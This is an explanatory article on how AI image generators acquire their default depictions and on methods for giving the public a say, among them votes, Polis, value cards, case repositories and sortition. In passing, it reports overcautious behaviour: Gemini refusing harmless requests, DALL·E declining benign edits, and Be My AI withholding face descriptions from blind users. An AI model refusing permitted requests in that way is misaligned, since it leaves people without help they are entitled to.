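# Public Participation in Setting the Values of AI Image Generators

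## How image generators come to carry values, and who sets them now

Public participation in setting the values of AI image generators means giving people outside the companies that build them a say in what the generators show, what they refuse to show, and how they fill in details that a request leaves open. An image generator, or text-to-image model, produces a picture from a written description such as "a nurse helping a CEO". This description does not specify either person's sex, age, skin colour or dress, but the picture has to show them. Such a request is an unspecified prompt, and the way the model fills in the missing details is its default. Defaults result from choices that people made about data, training, filters and rules, mostly inside a handful of companies. The same is true of video generators and of multimodal models, which handle more than one kind of material and can, for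 example, describe a photograph in words.

Four terms from political theory recur in proposals to give the public a say in these choices. Participation means that people affected by a decision help make it, whether by answering a survey or casting a binding vote. Deliberation is discussion before a decision, in which people hear information and each other's reasons and may change their minds. Voting combines many preferences into one result by a fixed rule. A decision has legitimacy when the people subject to it, including those who lost, have good reason to accept it. A process can have some of these without the others. For example, a company that polls a million users gets participation without deliberation, and an orderly vote may lack legitimacy if the wrong people voted.

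For now, the companies decide most of these matters alone, as Sharma, Potter and colleagues (2026) point out in *Democratic governance through DAO-based deliberation and voting for inclusive decision making*. These researchers are among the few who have put an image model's default to a vote.

### From a prompt to a picture

Developers start with a very large collection of captioned images. OpenAI used hundreds of millions for DALL·E 2, its 2022 model. During training, software adjusts the model's internal numbers until they match visual patterns to words. For a diffusion model, such as DALL·E 2, developers add random noise to the training images and train the model to remove it. To make a picture, the system converts the prompt into numbers that represent its meaning. It then starts from pure noise and removes a little at a time, using those numbers to guide each step. Different starting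 noise gives a different picture, so one prompt can produce a wide range of pictures, and questions about a model's defaults concern that whole range.

GPT-4o, which brought a new kind of image generation to ChatGPT in March 2025, is instead an autoregressive model, according to OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025). It builds its output piece by piece, predicting each piece from the ones before. Under either method, the mix of images a model produces tends to resemble the mix in its training data unless someone intervenes.

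Companies also wrap the model in other software. A request to ChatGPT typically goes to the chatbot, then through a check on the prompt, then to the image generator, and then through a check on the finished picture before the user sees it.

### Where the values enter

Values first enter an image generator through its training data, and a decision to filter out one kind of content can also change how the model depicts other things. *DALL·E 2 pre-training mitigations* describes how OpenAI filtered violent and sexual images out of the training set. OpenAI preferred losing harmless images to missing harmful ones, and most of the images it removed, about 5% of the data, broke no rule. It then compared versions of an earlier model trained with and without the filter. Given the prompt "a ceo", the unfiltered model produced more men than women, while the filtered model produced almost only men.

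The researchers suspected that the filter removed more pictures of women because the original data showed women in sexualized contexts more often and because the filter itself might be biased. Captions supported this, since filtering cut the frequency of "woman" by 14% and of "man" by 6%. The researchers then gave some of the remaining images more weight. A second program estimated how likely each image was to come from the unfiltered set, and an image with a probability of 0.8 counted 0.8/0.2 = 4 times in training. With these weights, the frequency of each word differed from the original data by only about 1%. The weighting was meant to undo the filter's effect, not to correct the imbalance already in the original data.

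OpenAI's staff made all of these choices, and outsiders know about them because OpenAI chose to publish them. Later disclosures give less detail. For training data, OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023) lists "publicly available and licensed sources", and the *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* (2026) lists the public internet, partners, users and human trainers. Outsiders can't tell from these categories how many nurses, for example, appear in the training images.

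After the main training, developers fine-tune the model, which means training it further to change its behaviour. Much of the material for this comes from preference ratings, in which people judge outputs. A rater may see two pictures for one prompt and pick the better one, and methods such as direct preference optimization then make pictures of the preferred kind more likely. The model learns the raters' tastes this way without anyone writing them down. If raters keep choosing the younger and slimmer nurse, the model will tend to produce younger and slimmer nurses. OpenAI's *Sora System Card*, which covers a video model, lists the sources of human feedback as AI trainers, employees and red teamers, who are people engaged to provoke bad outputs. Readers can learn little from these job titles about where the raters live or what instructions they had.

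The chatbot can also rewrite the prompt, following standing instructions that the company writes. A user who types five words may get a picture made from a paragraph in which the chatbot has specified a sex, a setting and a style. *Prompt fidelity of ChatGPT4o / Dall-E3 text-to-image visualisations* (Spennemann, 2025) checked whether images made from such prompts contained what the prompts specified, using 200 pictures of women in creative industries and 230 of museum curators. That comparison requires the rewritten prompt. If a picture of a nurse shows a woman, an ordinary user who looks only at the picture can't tell whether the chatbot or the image model made the nurse a woman.

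Setting the strictness of filters, which seem the most technical of these layers, means judging whether it is worse to let a harmful image through or to block a permitted one. OpenAI tested GPT-4o's image safeguards on thousands of hostile conversations, first with only the filters on prompts and pictures, then with the chatbot's own refusals added. The refusals raised the share of safe results from 95.5% to 97.1%, but lowered the share of permitted requests that went through from 94.1% to 85.6%. On prompts that reflected real-world use, the latter share fell only from 99.6% to 99.3%.

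OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026) gives more recent figures. In the standard mode, prompts designed to cause trouble produced 3,112 images, of which an automated grader judged 685 to violate policy. The two layers of filtering together caught 658 of those and missed 27. These figures are useful for measuring how well the filters enforce OpenAI's own policy, but they don't measure whether the policy is good.

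Written rules are the most visible layer. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November, prohibit non-consensual intimate content, the sexualization of anyone under 18, and the use of a person's likeness without consent "in ways that could confuse authenticity". Users can appeal against enforcement, but the policies offer no comparable procedure for contesting the rules. They also contain nothing about who should appear in the image when a user asks for "a nurse".

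An outsider therefore has to rely on measurements to learn a generator's defaults, and OpenAI has been publishing fewer measurements. Its March 2025 system card had tables on the sex, race and skin tone of the people in GPT-4o's pictures. The cards for Images 2.0 and Images 2.5 have no such tables and report results by category of harm instead.

At each of these points, the people in charge face value trade-offs, where serving one aim means giving up some of another. With images, they repeatedly have to weigh varied depiction against statistical or historical accuracy, freedom to create against protection of the people depicted, and one visual norm against many cultural ones.

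### Who appears when the prompt does not say

Sharma and colleagues built their study around the prompt "A nurse helping a CEO", for which image models tend to produce a female nurse and a male executive. One American participant saw no problem with this, because "86% of nurses are women" (the participant's own figure, not an official statistic).

If a model made 100 pictures of nurses and matched a workforce that is 86% female, 86 would show a woman and 14 a man. An even split would give 50 of each. The model could also exaggerate the majority, and there is evidence that some models have. Mind the Product's *How ChatGPT learned to mask its image bias without fixing it* cites a 2023 Bloomberg analysis of the image generator Stable Diffusion, in which women appeared in 7% of the pictures of doctors although they make up 39% of American doctors. The odds of a doctor being a woman were 39:61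 in the workforce and 7:93 in the pictures, a difference of a factor of about 8.5. The same distortion applied to nurses would give 98 women and 2 men.

The CEO complicates matters. Suppose, purely for illustration, that 10% of chief executives are women and that the model settles the sex of each figure independently. Rounded to whole pictures, the 100 then look like this:

| Behaviour of the model | Female nurse, male CEO | Female nurse, female CEO | Male nurse, male CEO | Male nurse, female CEO |
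|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matches the workforce | 77 | 9 | 13 | 1 |
| Splits evenly | 25 | 25 | 25 | 25 |
| Exaggerates the majority | 97 | 1 | 2 | 0 |

Someone who wants accuracy and someone who objects to stereotypes can both cite the top row, because the statistics are right and the stereotype fills three quarters of the pictures. The number of pictures a person sees also matters. With four pictures per request, the chance of at least one male nurse is about 45% if the model matches the workforce, 94% if it splits evenly and 8% if it exaggerates. With a single picture, an accurate model and an exaggerating one will usually both show a woman, which may be why several participants asked for a set of images to choose from.

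Whether the images are accurate also depends on the population they are compared with. A participant from the Global South told the researchers that "almost 100% of nurses are women", and for that person the bottom row is close to accurate. Counting the figures also relies on convention. Luccioni, Akiki and colleagues note in *Stable Bias* that definitions of diversity rely on the social categories of living people, but a generated figure has no sex or ethnicity, only an appearance that someone has to classify.

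OpenAI made an early choice on this trade-off in 2022. *Reducing bias and improving safety in DALL·E 2* announced a technique for prompts that describe a person without giving race or gender, such as "firefighter". The stated aim was to reflect "the diversity of the world's population", which differs from the make-up of any country's fire service. OpenAI reported that users were 12 times more likely to say that the images included people of diverse backgrounds, but it gave no starting rate, so we can't tell from this figure how varied the images became. OpenAI also didn't explain how the technique worked, except to say that it operated "at the system level".

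Google went further in the same direction, then switched off its Gemini app's ability to generate images of people in February 2024, three weeks after introducing it. Users had been posting historical scenes with implausible casts, including Black and Asian soldiers in Nazi-era German uniforms. Raghavan (2024), the senior vice president responsible, explained in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better* that the team had tuned the feature to show a range of people, which made sense for a request like "someone walking a dog", but had failed to allow for prompts where a range was clearly wrong. The model had also become far more cautious than intended and refused harmless requests. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, told staff that the results were "completely unacceptable" and promised new product guidelines and a better launch process (Michigan Public, 2024).

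*Rendering misrepresentation* (Baum and Villasenor, 2024) concluded that attempts to fix stereotypes had backfired, leaving some pictures with too little variety and others with variety where it didn't belong. That seems fair for the systems of the time. Google's failure is weaker evidence against varied defaults in general, since Google attributed it to tuning that ignored context, which developers can test for. OpenAI now runs such tests. On prompts such as "the founding fathers", which have a historically correct answer, it reported that DALL·E 3 produced the expected attributes 92% of the time and GPT-4o 97%.

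The same card reports that when open prompts described one person, 79% of GPT-4o's subjects were men, compared with 86% for DALL·E 3. Most prompts were more lopsided than that average. OpenAI ran each prompt 20 times, and only 46% of prompts produced both men and women, while the rest returned the same sex all 20 times. If every prompt had produced men 79% of the time, about 99% of prompts would have given a mix.

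OpenAI writes that there is no single "correct" balance, but its metric favors an even split. It scores skew by Shannon entropy, which for two classes is H = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p), where p is the share of one class. The score is 0 when everyone is of one sex and 1 for an even split. OpenAI names higher entropy as a measure of progress, so a model that matched the 86% figure for nurses exactly would score 0.58 and still have room to improve by that measure. GPT-4o averaged 0.27, and at that level more variety would probably bring many professions closer to the statistics too.

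### Freedom to create and protection of the people shown

Real people depicted in generated images have a stake in them, even when someone else requests the image. In 2022, OpenAI's DALL·E 2 rejected uploads with realistic faces and attempts to depict public figures. OpenAI relaxed this policy in March 2025, allowing GPT-4o to depict adult public figures, subject to rules on sexual, violent and hateful imagery. Public figures could opt out. OpenAI still refused requests for images in the style of a living artist and did not allow users to edit photorealistic images of children.

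Jang (2025), writing as OpenAI's head of model behaviour, explained the reasoning in *Thoughts on setting policy for new AI capabilities*. She argued that broad bans always feel safest to the people who impose them, because nobody sees the jokes, lessons and satire that a ban prevents. She also thought some earlier refusals were themselves insulting. The model used to decline requests to make a person's eyes "look more Asian" or to make someone heavier, which implied that these traits were offensive. OpenAI also began to allow swastikas in some educational and cultural settings.

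She writes in her essay that "AI lab employees should not be the arbiters" of what people may create. This is a persuasive argument against a small group imposing its taste, but AI lab employees also wrote the new policy. They left some decisions to individual users and others to the people depicted, who must know about the opt-out list and act on it. Neither group helped decide that people would have to opt out rather than opt in. For Sora, OpenAI put the burden on users instead. According to OpenAI's *Creating with Sora safely*, users who upload a photo of people to make a video must first attest that those people consent.

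Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, showed what can happen when protection fails. In late 2025 and early 2026, users of X could have Grok alter photos of real people with a short text request, and many used it to undress them. The research group AI Forensics examined images from 50,000 posts that mentioned Grok in the last week of December. Computer Weekly reported that 53% of the images contained people in "minimal attire", and 81% of these people presented as women. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) puts the number of child sexual abuse images at 23,000 or more.

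Regulators responded within days. Britain's online safety regulator contacted X and, a week later, opened a formal investigation on 12 January (Ofcom, 2026). According to DW, X then announced that Grok would no longer edit images of real people to show them in revealing clothing, for any user anywhere. But X blocked newly generated images of real people in underwear or swimwear only "in those jurisdictions where it's illegal". xAI also restricted image creation to paying subscribers.

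Existing laws were only partly suited to the problem. RPC's *Online safety regulators investigate X over Grok AI chatbot images* explains that the British Online Safety Act requires platforms to protect users from illegal content, while the EU's Digital Services Act requires them to assess and reduce systemic risks. Both laws address the platform where a picture circulates. In February the British regulator, Ofcom, acknowledged in *Investigation into X, and scope of the Online Safety Act* (2026) that the Act has limits for AI chatbots. IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) reported that an investigation in June still found such material on Grok. Updates on the British case were still appearing in October, including Ofcom's *Monitoring X's response to hate and terror content, and Grok investigation latest* (2026). An EU ban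 on AI tools that undress people took effect in the first week of December, and Vergnolle asks whether Europe needed another rule or better enforcement of those it had.

Legislation is one way for the public to decide through its representatives, and legislators have clearly rejected sexual images of people who never agreed to them. But they acted after the harm was done, and their laws set only the outer limit of what a model may produce. The laws at issue in the Grok case leave a company free to choose its defaults.

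Restrictions meant to protect people can also burden the wrong ones. Be My Eyes is an app that connects blind people with sighted volunteers, and its Be My AI service uses an OpenAI model to describe users' photographs. *Inclusive.AI*, by Sharma, Kwon and colleagues, recounts the outcry when the service withheld descriptions of pictures that contained human faces or figures. The paper classes this as a privacy decision, presumably because a system that describes faces might help someone identify strangers. But the restriction denied blind users information that sighted people get at a glance, such as who is smiling in a photo. These users had come to rely on the service and, as the paper stresses, had no visible part in the decision.

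### One visual norm or many

Some assumptions in a picture have nothing to do with who is in it. When Sharma and colleagues showed participants from the Global South their image of a nurse and a CEO, one found it odd that the two stood so close together and thought the image would look more typical if the nurse did not touch the CEO. The researchers heard no such comments from their American participants. A developer who checked only the sex and race of the figures would have missed this assumption about physical distance.

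A related fault is depicting everyone in a group the same way. A model might include plenty of Middle Eastern men but give every one a beard and traditional dress. Its totals by ethnicity would look fine, but people who know the region would find the pictures crude.

Companies notice such things unevenly, depending on whom they employ. Centific's *A Solution to DALL·E 2's AI Bias Problem* quotes the developer's admission, in a passage on monitoring DALL·E 2, that its safety analysts work mainly in the United States, are selected partly for their English, and are less well equipped to judge content from other places or even from some communities within the US. The categories they enforce are hardly universal either. The 2026 card for Images 2.5 includes religious figures and religious satire among the sensitive material in its safety tests, and countries differ sharply on how much protection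 such images deserve.

In 2022, OpenAI wanted DALL·E to reflect the world's population, but by March 2025 its "eventual goal" was to tailor responses to open prompts based on the user's location. This would suit the participant who sees only female nurses at home, and people elsewhere would not be given images based on an American average. But a male nurse in that participant's country could ask for pictures of nurses and never be shown a man.

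## Turning a dispute about pictures into a question people can answer

A male nurse might complain that an image generator never shows him a man when he asks for pictures of nurses. Before people can vote on this, someone has to decide what the complaint is about, which could be the share of men, the lack of any way to ask for them, or stereotypes in general. Someone then chooses the material that participants see, writes the question and decides which answers they can give. If participants write their own answers, someone has to sort and edit them, and a developer has to turn the result into an instruction or a set of training examples. Political scientists call the power to decide what gets asked, and in what terms, agenda control, and researchers have held most of it in the experiments run so far.

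*How Democratic is Open AI's Democratic Inputs Program?* (Moats and Ganguly, 2024) reviews ten OpenAI-funded pilot projects that designed ways for the public to guide AI. Most of the teams asked participants for principles, meaning general statements of what an AI system should or should not do. These teams were asking for solutions before anyone had asked what the problems were. One team told the reviewers that OpenAI preferred principles.

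To try the opposite, the two reviewers held a small discussion with teachers in Kolkata about using ChatGPT to write quiz questions, a text task. They expected the teachers to object to foreign examples such as the quick brown fox, but the teachers didn't mind it. One teacher instead worried that students would learn to predict the quiz if ChatGPT gave similar questions to teachers across the country. One informal discussion isn't enough to estimate how often researchers guess wrong, but a ballot on cultural bias would have missed this teacher's concern.

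Most attempts to put such questions to people use one of four formats:

| Format | What participants receive | What they produce | Main weakness | Tried on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reacting to pictures | One or more generated images | A rating, a choice or a comment | People respond to everything in the picture, including things unrelated to the dispute | Images |
| Writing and voting on statements | An open question and other people's statements | Statements with a level of support for each | Vague statements do well, and organizers edit heavily | Mainly text, with one adaptation for images |
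| Value cards | An interview with a chatbot | A short account of what the person pays attention to when choosing | The chatbot does much of the wording | Text |
| Judging cases | A detailed situation and several possible responses | A verdict on each response | Someone has to pick the cases and the details that vary | Text |

### Reacting to pictures

Showing people pictures seems the most direct method, because they can object to what they see without a theory of fairness. For *BAFIS*, Klassert, Ulges and Fu (2026) built a public website where visitors saw a prompt about an occupation, such as "A photo of the face of an accountant", with up to four images from each of two unnamed models. Visitors voted on which model did better on bias, on image quality and on matching the prompt, and could also answer "tie" or "both are bad". In a month the site collected 459 comparisons, or 1,377 votes.

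The researchers also used software to classify the faces. With English prompts, it labelled 43% of the faces from OpenAI's DALL·E 3 as white, against 70% for Midjourney, and DALL·E 3 came closer to an even split of men and women. Yet in the English-language comparisons, voters rated the two models almost equally on bias. Midjourney led by 11 points on the Elo scale, a rating system borrowed from chess, which corresponds to winning about 52% of the time.

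The wording may explain part of this. Klassert and colleagues defined bias relative to existing societal expectations, but their statistical measure compared the people shown with an even split. A voter who expects builders to be men could reasonably call four male builders unbiased. The number of images probably matters too, since four pictures show little of a model's range. In the German-language comparisons, where the models differed more (46% white faces against 81%), voters clearly preferred DALL·E 3.

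People also react to pictures in ways that the question's writer did not anticipate. In *Just a Strange Pic*, Wang, Díaz and colleagues (2025) asked 637 people to judge 1,000 images made from prompts meant to provoke harmful output. Each person saw about 50 images with their prompts, rated the harm to themselves and to others, and marked whether the content was biased, violent or sexually explicit. Participants could also comment on the images, and they left 5,372 comments. A third of them wrote nothing and 14% commented on more than 20 images, so the comments overrepresent frequent commenters.

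Many comments didn't fit the categories. Fear was the emotion people mentioned most, and they mentioned it fairly often even for pictures they had not marked as harmful. The instructions told them to focus on the image, but many also judged the prompt, and one wrote that the image was harmless "but the prompt definitely is". Some read distortion as harm. One person took a badly rendered face as "indicative of pain", while another, looking at a different picture, saw just "a bit of a distorted face". When people commented on nudity, they tended not to mention other concerns, so a picture that was both sexualized and stereotyped might get a complaint only about the sexualization.

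In the nurse and CEO example, if the CEO has a distorted hand in one picture, people's votes will partly reflect the hand as well as the stereotype. Distortion should matter less as models improve, but people will still react to clothes, lighting and facial expressions.

Small changes in the question also changed the answers. On a scale from 0 to 4, men gave an average harm score of 0.77 when asked about themselves and 1.13 when asked about others. Women gave average scores of 0.98 and 1.21. A developer could therefore report higher or lower public concern from the same people and the same pictures by choosing which question to ask.

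Wang and colleagues also conclude that the guidelines shaped which images people flagged and the moral language they used to explain why. The evidence about moral language is thin. Their automated classifier found no moral language in the instructions, but found some in 7% of the prompts and 24% of the comments, which suggests that people brought moral reasoning to a task written in neutral terms. To show that guidelines shape this language, researchers would have to give different guidelines to different groups, and the study describes only one version. The classifier was also weak, finding only 19% to 42% of the examples of each moral theme in a set of Reddit posts that trained people had already labelled. Comments contained moral language 30% of the time when the prompt did and 25% of the time otherwise, which is some evidence that the wording of the prompts had an effect.

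### Whether a vivid picture informs or steers

Images can also aid discussion. For *WeDesign*, Mushkani, Berard and Koseki (2025) ran a half-day workshop on the design of public spaces in Montréal. Each of the five groups had two or three residents, an architect or planner, and an AI specialist. The groups typed about 440 prompts into Stable Diffusion XL, an openly available text-to-image model, and got four pictures for each. The researchers also interviewed six planning professionals.

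The pictures did inform people. Residents who couldn't draw could see an idea within moments and argue about it, and participants found this livelier than sitting through a presentation. The planners said early visuals help non-specialists express what they want. People learned something about the model even when it failed. One group asked for wheelchair-friendly benches and got wheelchairs scattered around the scene, though the group still didn't learn what an accessible bench looks like.

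But the pictures also influenced the discussion. Wooden benches sometimes appeared when nobody had asked for wood, and participants then wrote "wooden bench" into their next prompts. Mushkani and colleagues present this as encouraging creativity, which is reasonable when people are designing a park. In a consultation about a model's defaults it would be a serious fault, because the model's tendencies would be mistaken for public preferences. French speakers also switched to English prompts because the model handled them better. One planner warned that "an infinity of images can create expectations too high".

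We can't tell from this workshop how strongly the pictures steered the discussion, since no group discussed the same spaces without them. The researchers watermarked the pictures and presented them as conversation starters. Participants asked for group voting and for sliders to set the weight of aims such as accessibility and heritage. As a further precaution, researchers could ask people to write down what they want before seeing any pictures, then show them pictures that differ mainly on the disputed point.

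### Statements that others vote on

Polis is an online platform where participants submit short statements and vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on other people's. In *Collective Constitutional AI*, Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024) used it to collect rules for a language model from 1,002 American adults. The researchers made decisions throughout the process, even though any participant could add a statement.

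The researchers began with 21 statements of their own. Before adding a statement, participants had to vote on 30, or on all of them if there were fewer, so they had seen examples of what a statement should look like. Participants submitted 1,127 statements, of which 275 remained after moderation. Many cuts were routine, such as duplicates and nonsense, but the researchers also removed "The AI should report illegal activity" as irrelevant because the model had no means of reporting anything. That was true of the model, but the removal meant that nobody voted on whether a model should have that ability.

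The researchers then merged similar statements and rewrote them for training, so that "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful". They left the model to resolve conflicts between principles. Huang and colleagues disclose these choices and argue that 21 seed statements among 275 are unlikely to have changed the result much. That may be true of the statements' content, but the argument is less convincing for their form, because people learn from early examples to write short, general rules.

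On Remesh, a similar platform, participants get background information, answer an open question in their own words, and then vote on each other's answers. Konya, Schirch and colleagues (2023), in *Democratic Policy Development using Collective Dialogues and AI*, used it to write rules for AI assistants on medical advice, vaccines, and wars and conflicts. OpenAI's GPT-4 turned widely supported answers into draft clauses, the organizers chose among these drafts, experts revised the text, and further groups of the public commented and voted. Each run involved at least 1,500 Americans, took about two weeks and cost around $10,000. The final policies had 75% to 81% support.

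The organizers had considerable influence here too, which Konya and colleagues list as a limitation. The organizers chose the background material, questions, experts and edits, so careless or partisan organizers could have produced a different policy from the same public.

One clause in the policy on wars does cover pictures. It prohibits AI systems from generating text, images or videos about conflicts that mimic credible news. But participants discussed the rules entirely in writing, and a general rule against imitation news doesn't settle hard cases, such as a fake newsreel for a feature film. Voters would probably see the difficulty sooner if they were shown the newsreel.

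Moats and Ganguly describe how InclusiveAI, the project behind the nurse-and-CEO experiments, used a modified version of Polis in which a chatbot moderated the discussion. Participants then voted on four options.

### Value cards

In *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024) object that Polis finds agreement on arbitrary comments. People can support one of their examples, "The AI should be fun", for quite different reasons, and it gives a model little guidance. They propose interviewing people about a specific situation until it is clear what those people care about.

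The researchers tested this on 500 Americans, using a language model and three situations they had chosen. In one, a Christian girl asks ChatGPT for advice about an abortion. A chatbot asked each participant what ChatGPT should consider in its reply. If the participant answered with a slogan, the chatbot asked about an occasion when they had acted on that belief and what they had paid attention to. It then wrote a value card with a title, a summary and a list of things to attend to, which the participant could edit. For the vote, participants read short stories about someone moving from one value to another and said whether that person had become wiser.

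The interview is an improvement on asking for slogans, and 89% of participants thought their value was placed fairly relative to the others. The vote is less persuasive because GPT-4 wrote the stories under instructions to make each change look like a plausible gain in wisdom, so participants were answering a leading question. The researchers acknowledge that the model's bias could sway people, but they didn't measure how much.

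Cards can also misrepresent the people they describe. In *AI and My Values* (2026), researchers showed the values that a chatbot had extracted from conversations to the participants, who reacted with discomfort and confusion as well as recognition. Even a card that someone fully endorses may give little guidance. A participant might endorse the card "notice who could feel left out" for the nurse picture, but that card would fit a model that shows 14 male nurses in 100 as well as one that shows 50.

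The closest counterpart for images is the system in *Adaptive Prompt Elicitation for Text-to-Image Generation* (2026), which asks a user questions and turns the answers into a prompt. The answers show what one person wants from one picture. Two users who want opposite things each get the picture they want, so nobody has to decide what the default should be.

### Cases instead of principles

Courts in common-law countries build up rules from decisions about particular disputes. In *Case Repositories*, Feng, Chen and colleagues (2023) apply the same idea to AI, using requests for legal advice from a chatbot. They collected 33 cases, many of them from an online forum, and asked 20 legal experts which details would change the right response. For a question about a mobile game company, the experts named details such as the states where it operated and whether children played. GPT-4 then wrote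 variations of each case. In the final step, members of the public rate five fixed kinds of response, ranging from a refusal to a specific answer with facts.

The main argument for this format in *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) is that people can agree on a particular case when they would struggle to agree on a principle. They also don't have to guess how a model will interpret a word like "fair". But whoever picks the cases, names the details and writes the list of responses gains control over the agenda. If the experts don't think of a detail, the public probably won't see cases in which it varies.

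An image version could keep the prompt "a nurse helping a CEO" and vary the purpose, which might be a scene set in 1955, a hospital recruitment poster or a school careers leaflet. Two people who disagree about stereotypes might both accept a female nurse in the 1955 scene and both want a mixture in the leaflet. A developer could do more with those verdicts than with a principle. But many users give no purpose, and the dispute began with a prompt that gave none.

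### The nurse and the CEO, asked four ways

An organizer who wants a public decision on this prompt could ask people whether they agree that "image generators should avoid reinforcing stereotypes about jobs." Most people would probably agree, including some who want an even split of men and women and some who consider an 86% female nursing workforce a fact, not a stereotype. The question doesn't let them say how many men they want to see. If the organizer also asks whether pictures should reflect the real world, the same people may agree again, leaving the developer with two popular principles that conflict.

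A question such as "Out of 100 pictures, how many should show a male nurse?" requires a specific answer. Someone who wants to match the American workforce can say 14, someone who wants an even split can say 50, and the participant who told Sharma and colleagues that almost all nurses are women can say 0 or 1. But people can't answer "it depends on the country" or "ask the user", and the participant who thought the two figures stood too close together can't express that objection as a percentage.

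The number also doesn't determine who appears together. Suppose voters choose 50 male nurses and, in a second question, 50 female CEOs. A model could satisfy both choices by always pairing people of the same gender, and then no picture would show a female nurse with a male CEO. It could also satisfy both by always pairing a man with a woman, and then 50 pictures would. Someone who objects to seeing a woman assist a powerful man would care a great deal about the difference, but neither question lets them express that objection.

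The organizer could ask about user control instead: "Should the generator ask whether the nurse is a man or a woman before it makes the picture?" This question suits people who see the matter as one of personal choice, but it leaves no room for the view that the overall mix of pictures affects everyone who sees them, whoever requested them. Even if people answer "yes", the generator will still need a default for users who skip the question.

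Finally, the organizer could show two pictures, one with a female nurse and a male CEO and the other with a male nurse and a female CEO, and ask which is better. Voters could not ask for a mixture. If they all wanted the pictures to match the workforce, then on the illustrative figures used earlier they would want the first picture 77 times in 100 and the second once. Each of them would sensibly pick the first, and a developer who took the vote literally would build a model that never showed the second.

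Showing voters sets of pictures helps, but the sets have to be large. With sets of four, voters often could not tell an accurate model from one that exaggerates. Two grids of 100 small pictures would show the difference at a glance. The organizer would still choose which two grids to compare, so the ballot should also let people reject both and say why.

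## Who takes part, and whom they represent

A vote on how image generators should depict nurses could produce opposite results in different countries. An organizer therefore has to decide which public should vote, and then find participants who represent it. A panel can match Britain's adult population almost exactly and still be the wrong group to decide how a generator depicts Nigerians.

### Four possible publics

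A company can reach its users more easily than it can reach other people, and users have a real claim to decide. They know what the tool does and run into its refusals. If Be My AI had asked its users to vote on whether it should describe faces, the voters would mostly have been blind people, who had the most to lose from the restriction.

But the people in a picture may never use the tool that made it. If Grok's subscribers had voted on editing photos of strangers, the voters would have included the people who used it to undress women in photos, but not most of those women. The male nurse also sees generated pictures on posters and websites, whether or not he makes any.

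The citizens of one country are a broader public, because they include people who don't use the tool. An organizer can also check a panel against the country's census figures, and the country's legislature can turn a recommendation into law. Huang and colleagues recruited Americans to write rules for a chatbot, as did Konya and colleagues. One objection to recruiting from a single country is that companies offer the same generator in many. If only Americans had judged the picture of the nurse and the CEO, perhaps nobody would have mentioned how close together the two stood.

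Many democratic theorists argue that everyone affected by a decision should have a say in it. *AI Alignment Breaks at the Edge* (2026) objects that AI governance often treats affected communities as sources of data and gives them no authority. It proposes paid community bodies with power over what developers test and when they may release a high-risk system.

It is hard to know how far this principle extends. The way a generator depicts "a nurse" by default affects everyone who sees the pictures, including patients and children choosing careers. Nobody can list all these people in order to sample them, and some have far more at stake than others. The principle is easier to apply to edits of real photographs. Anyone with a photo online could be a victim, and in many countries that is most of the adult population, so a national panel would come close to representing the people affected.

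The narrowest option is to ask the people generators most often misrepresent, since they notice faults that others overlook. *Investigating Disability Representations in Text-to-Image Models* (2026) describes an evaluation in which disabled people helped write the prompts and assessed the results. They found harmful stereotypes, tokenistic pictures and a tendency to depict disabled people as white. The paper also cites the observation that a wheelchair or other aid is sometimes more visible than the person.

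Outsiders can also see more harm than the group itself does. The clearest comparison, *ModelCitizens* (2025), used toxicity ratings of text rather than images. Outsiders gave lower ratings than members of the targeted group for content about Asian people, but higher ratings for content about Black people, LGBTQ+ people and women. If the members' ratings are the right standard, a well-meaning panel of outsiders could leave one group unprotected and ban material that another group doesn't mind.

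But members of a group often disagree about pictures of themselves. In *Back to the Communities* (2025), groups judged generated pictures of their own cultures. The only woman in the Nigerian group was also the only member still living in Nigeria, and unlike the others, she found certain depictions demeaning. An organizer who wants the Nigerian view has to decide whether to include emigrants. Irish participants noticed alcohol in many of the family pictures. Some laughed about people "looking adoringly at a pint of Guinness", although the written summary described an accumulation of "microaggressions".

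Hall, Bell and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Geographic Inclusion in the Evaluation of Text-to-Image Models*, recommend asking people both inside and outside a region to judge pictures of it. The researchers, most of them at Meta, collected 65,000 judgments from people in Africa, Europe and Southeast Asia on real and generated pictures of everyday things such as cars, cooking pots and shopfronts. People in different places often disagreed about whether an exaggerated, stereotypical picture was representative of a region, and some of their answers reinforced the stereotypes. The study had its own problem of representation, since each region had only 15 to 25 participants, and all of Africa was treated as one region.

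None of these publics is the right one to consult on every question. Users have the best claim to decide matters that mainly affect them, such as whether the generator asks a question before making a picture. People who appear in photographs should have more say over edits to those photographs than the people who request the edits. How the generator depicts nurses by default is an intermediate case, because it affects the general public a little and nurses somewhat more.

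### Ways of recruiting, and who stays out

An open invitation costs little and excludes nobody by rule, but it misses people who never hear of it or don't have the time, and a campaign group can fill it with supporters. The BAFIS website, for example, let anyone who visited compare pictures of people at work and vote.

Paid online panels reach people who aren't interested enough in AI to volunteer, but only those who have already signed up with the panel company. Organizers often add quotas, which set how many participants must come from each age group, region and so on. Quotas control only the traits that organizers chose to count, usually one at a time. For example, a panel can have the right share of women and of people over 65 but include no women over 65.

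Sortition chooses participants by lottery. The lottery often draws from a pool of volunteers, so the organizers have to correct for who volunteered. Suppose 1,000 people volunteer, 200 of them over 55, and the organizers want a panel of 100 with 40 people over 55. They would give each older volunteer a 20% chance of selection (40 of 200) and each younger volunteer a 7.5% chance (60 of 800). When there are many traits to balance, organizers use software to find panels that meet every quota. An algorithm called LEXIMIN makes the smallest chance any volunteer has as large as the quotas allow, then the next smallest, and so on.

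*Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF* (Sana, Wu and Wells, 2026) tested whether choosing raters by sortition changes a language model. There seems to be no equivalent test for image generators. The researchers drew a panel of 145 from the 1,394 people who had rated chatbot answers for PRISM, a public dataset. The panel matched American adults to within 4.4 percentage points on seven traits, including religion and education. The researchers then used DPO to fine-tune a model on the panel's preferences alone.

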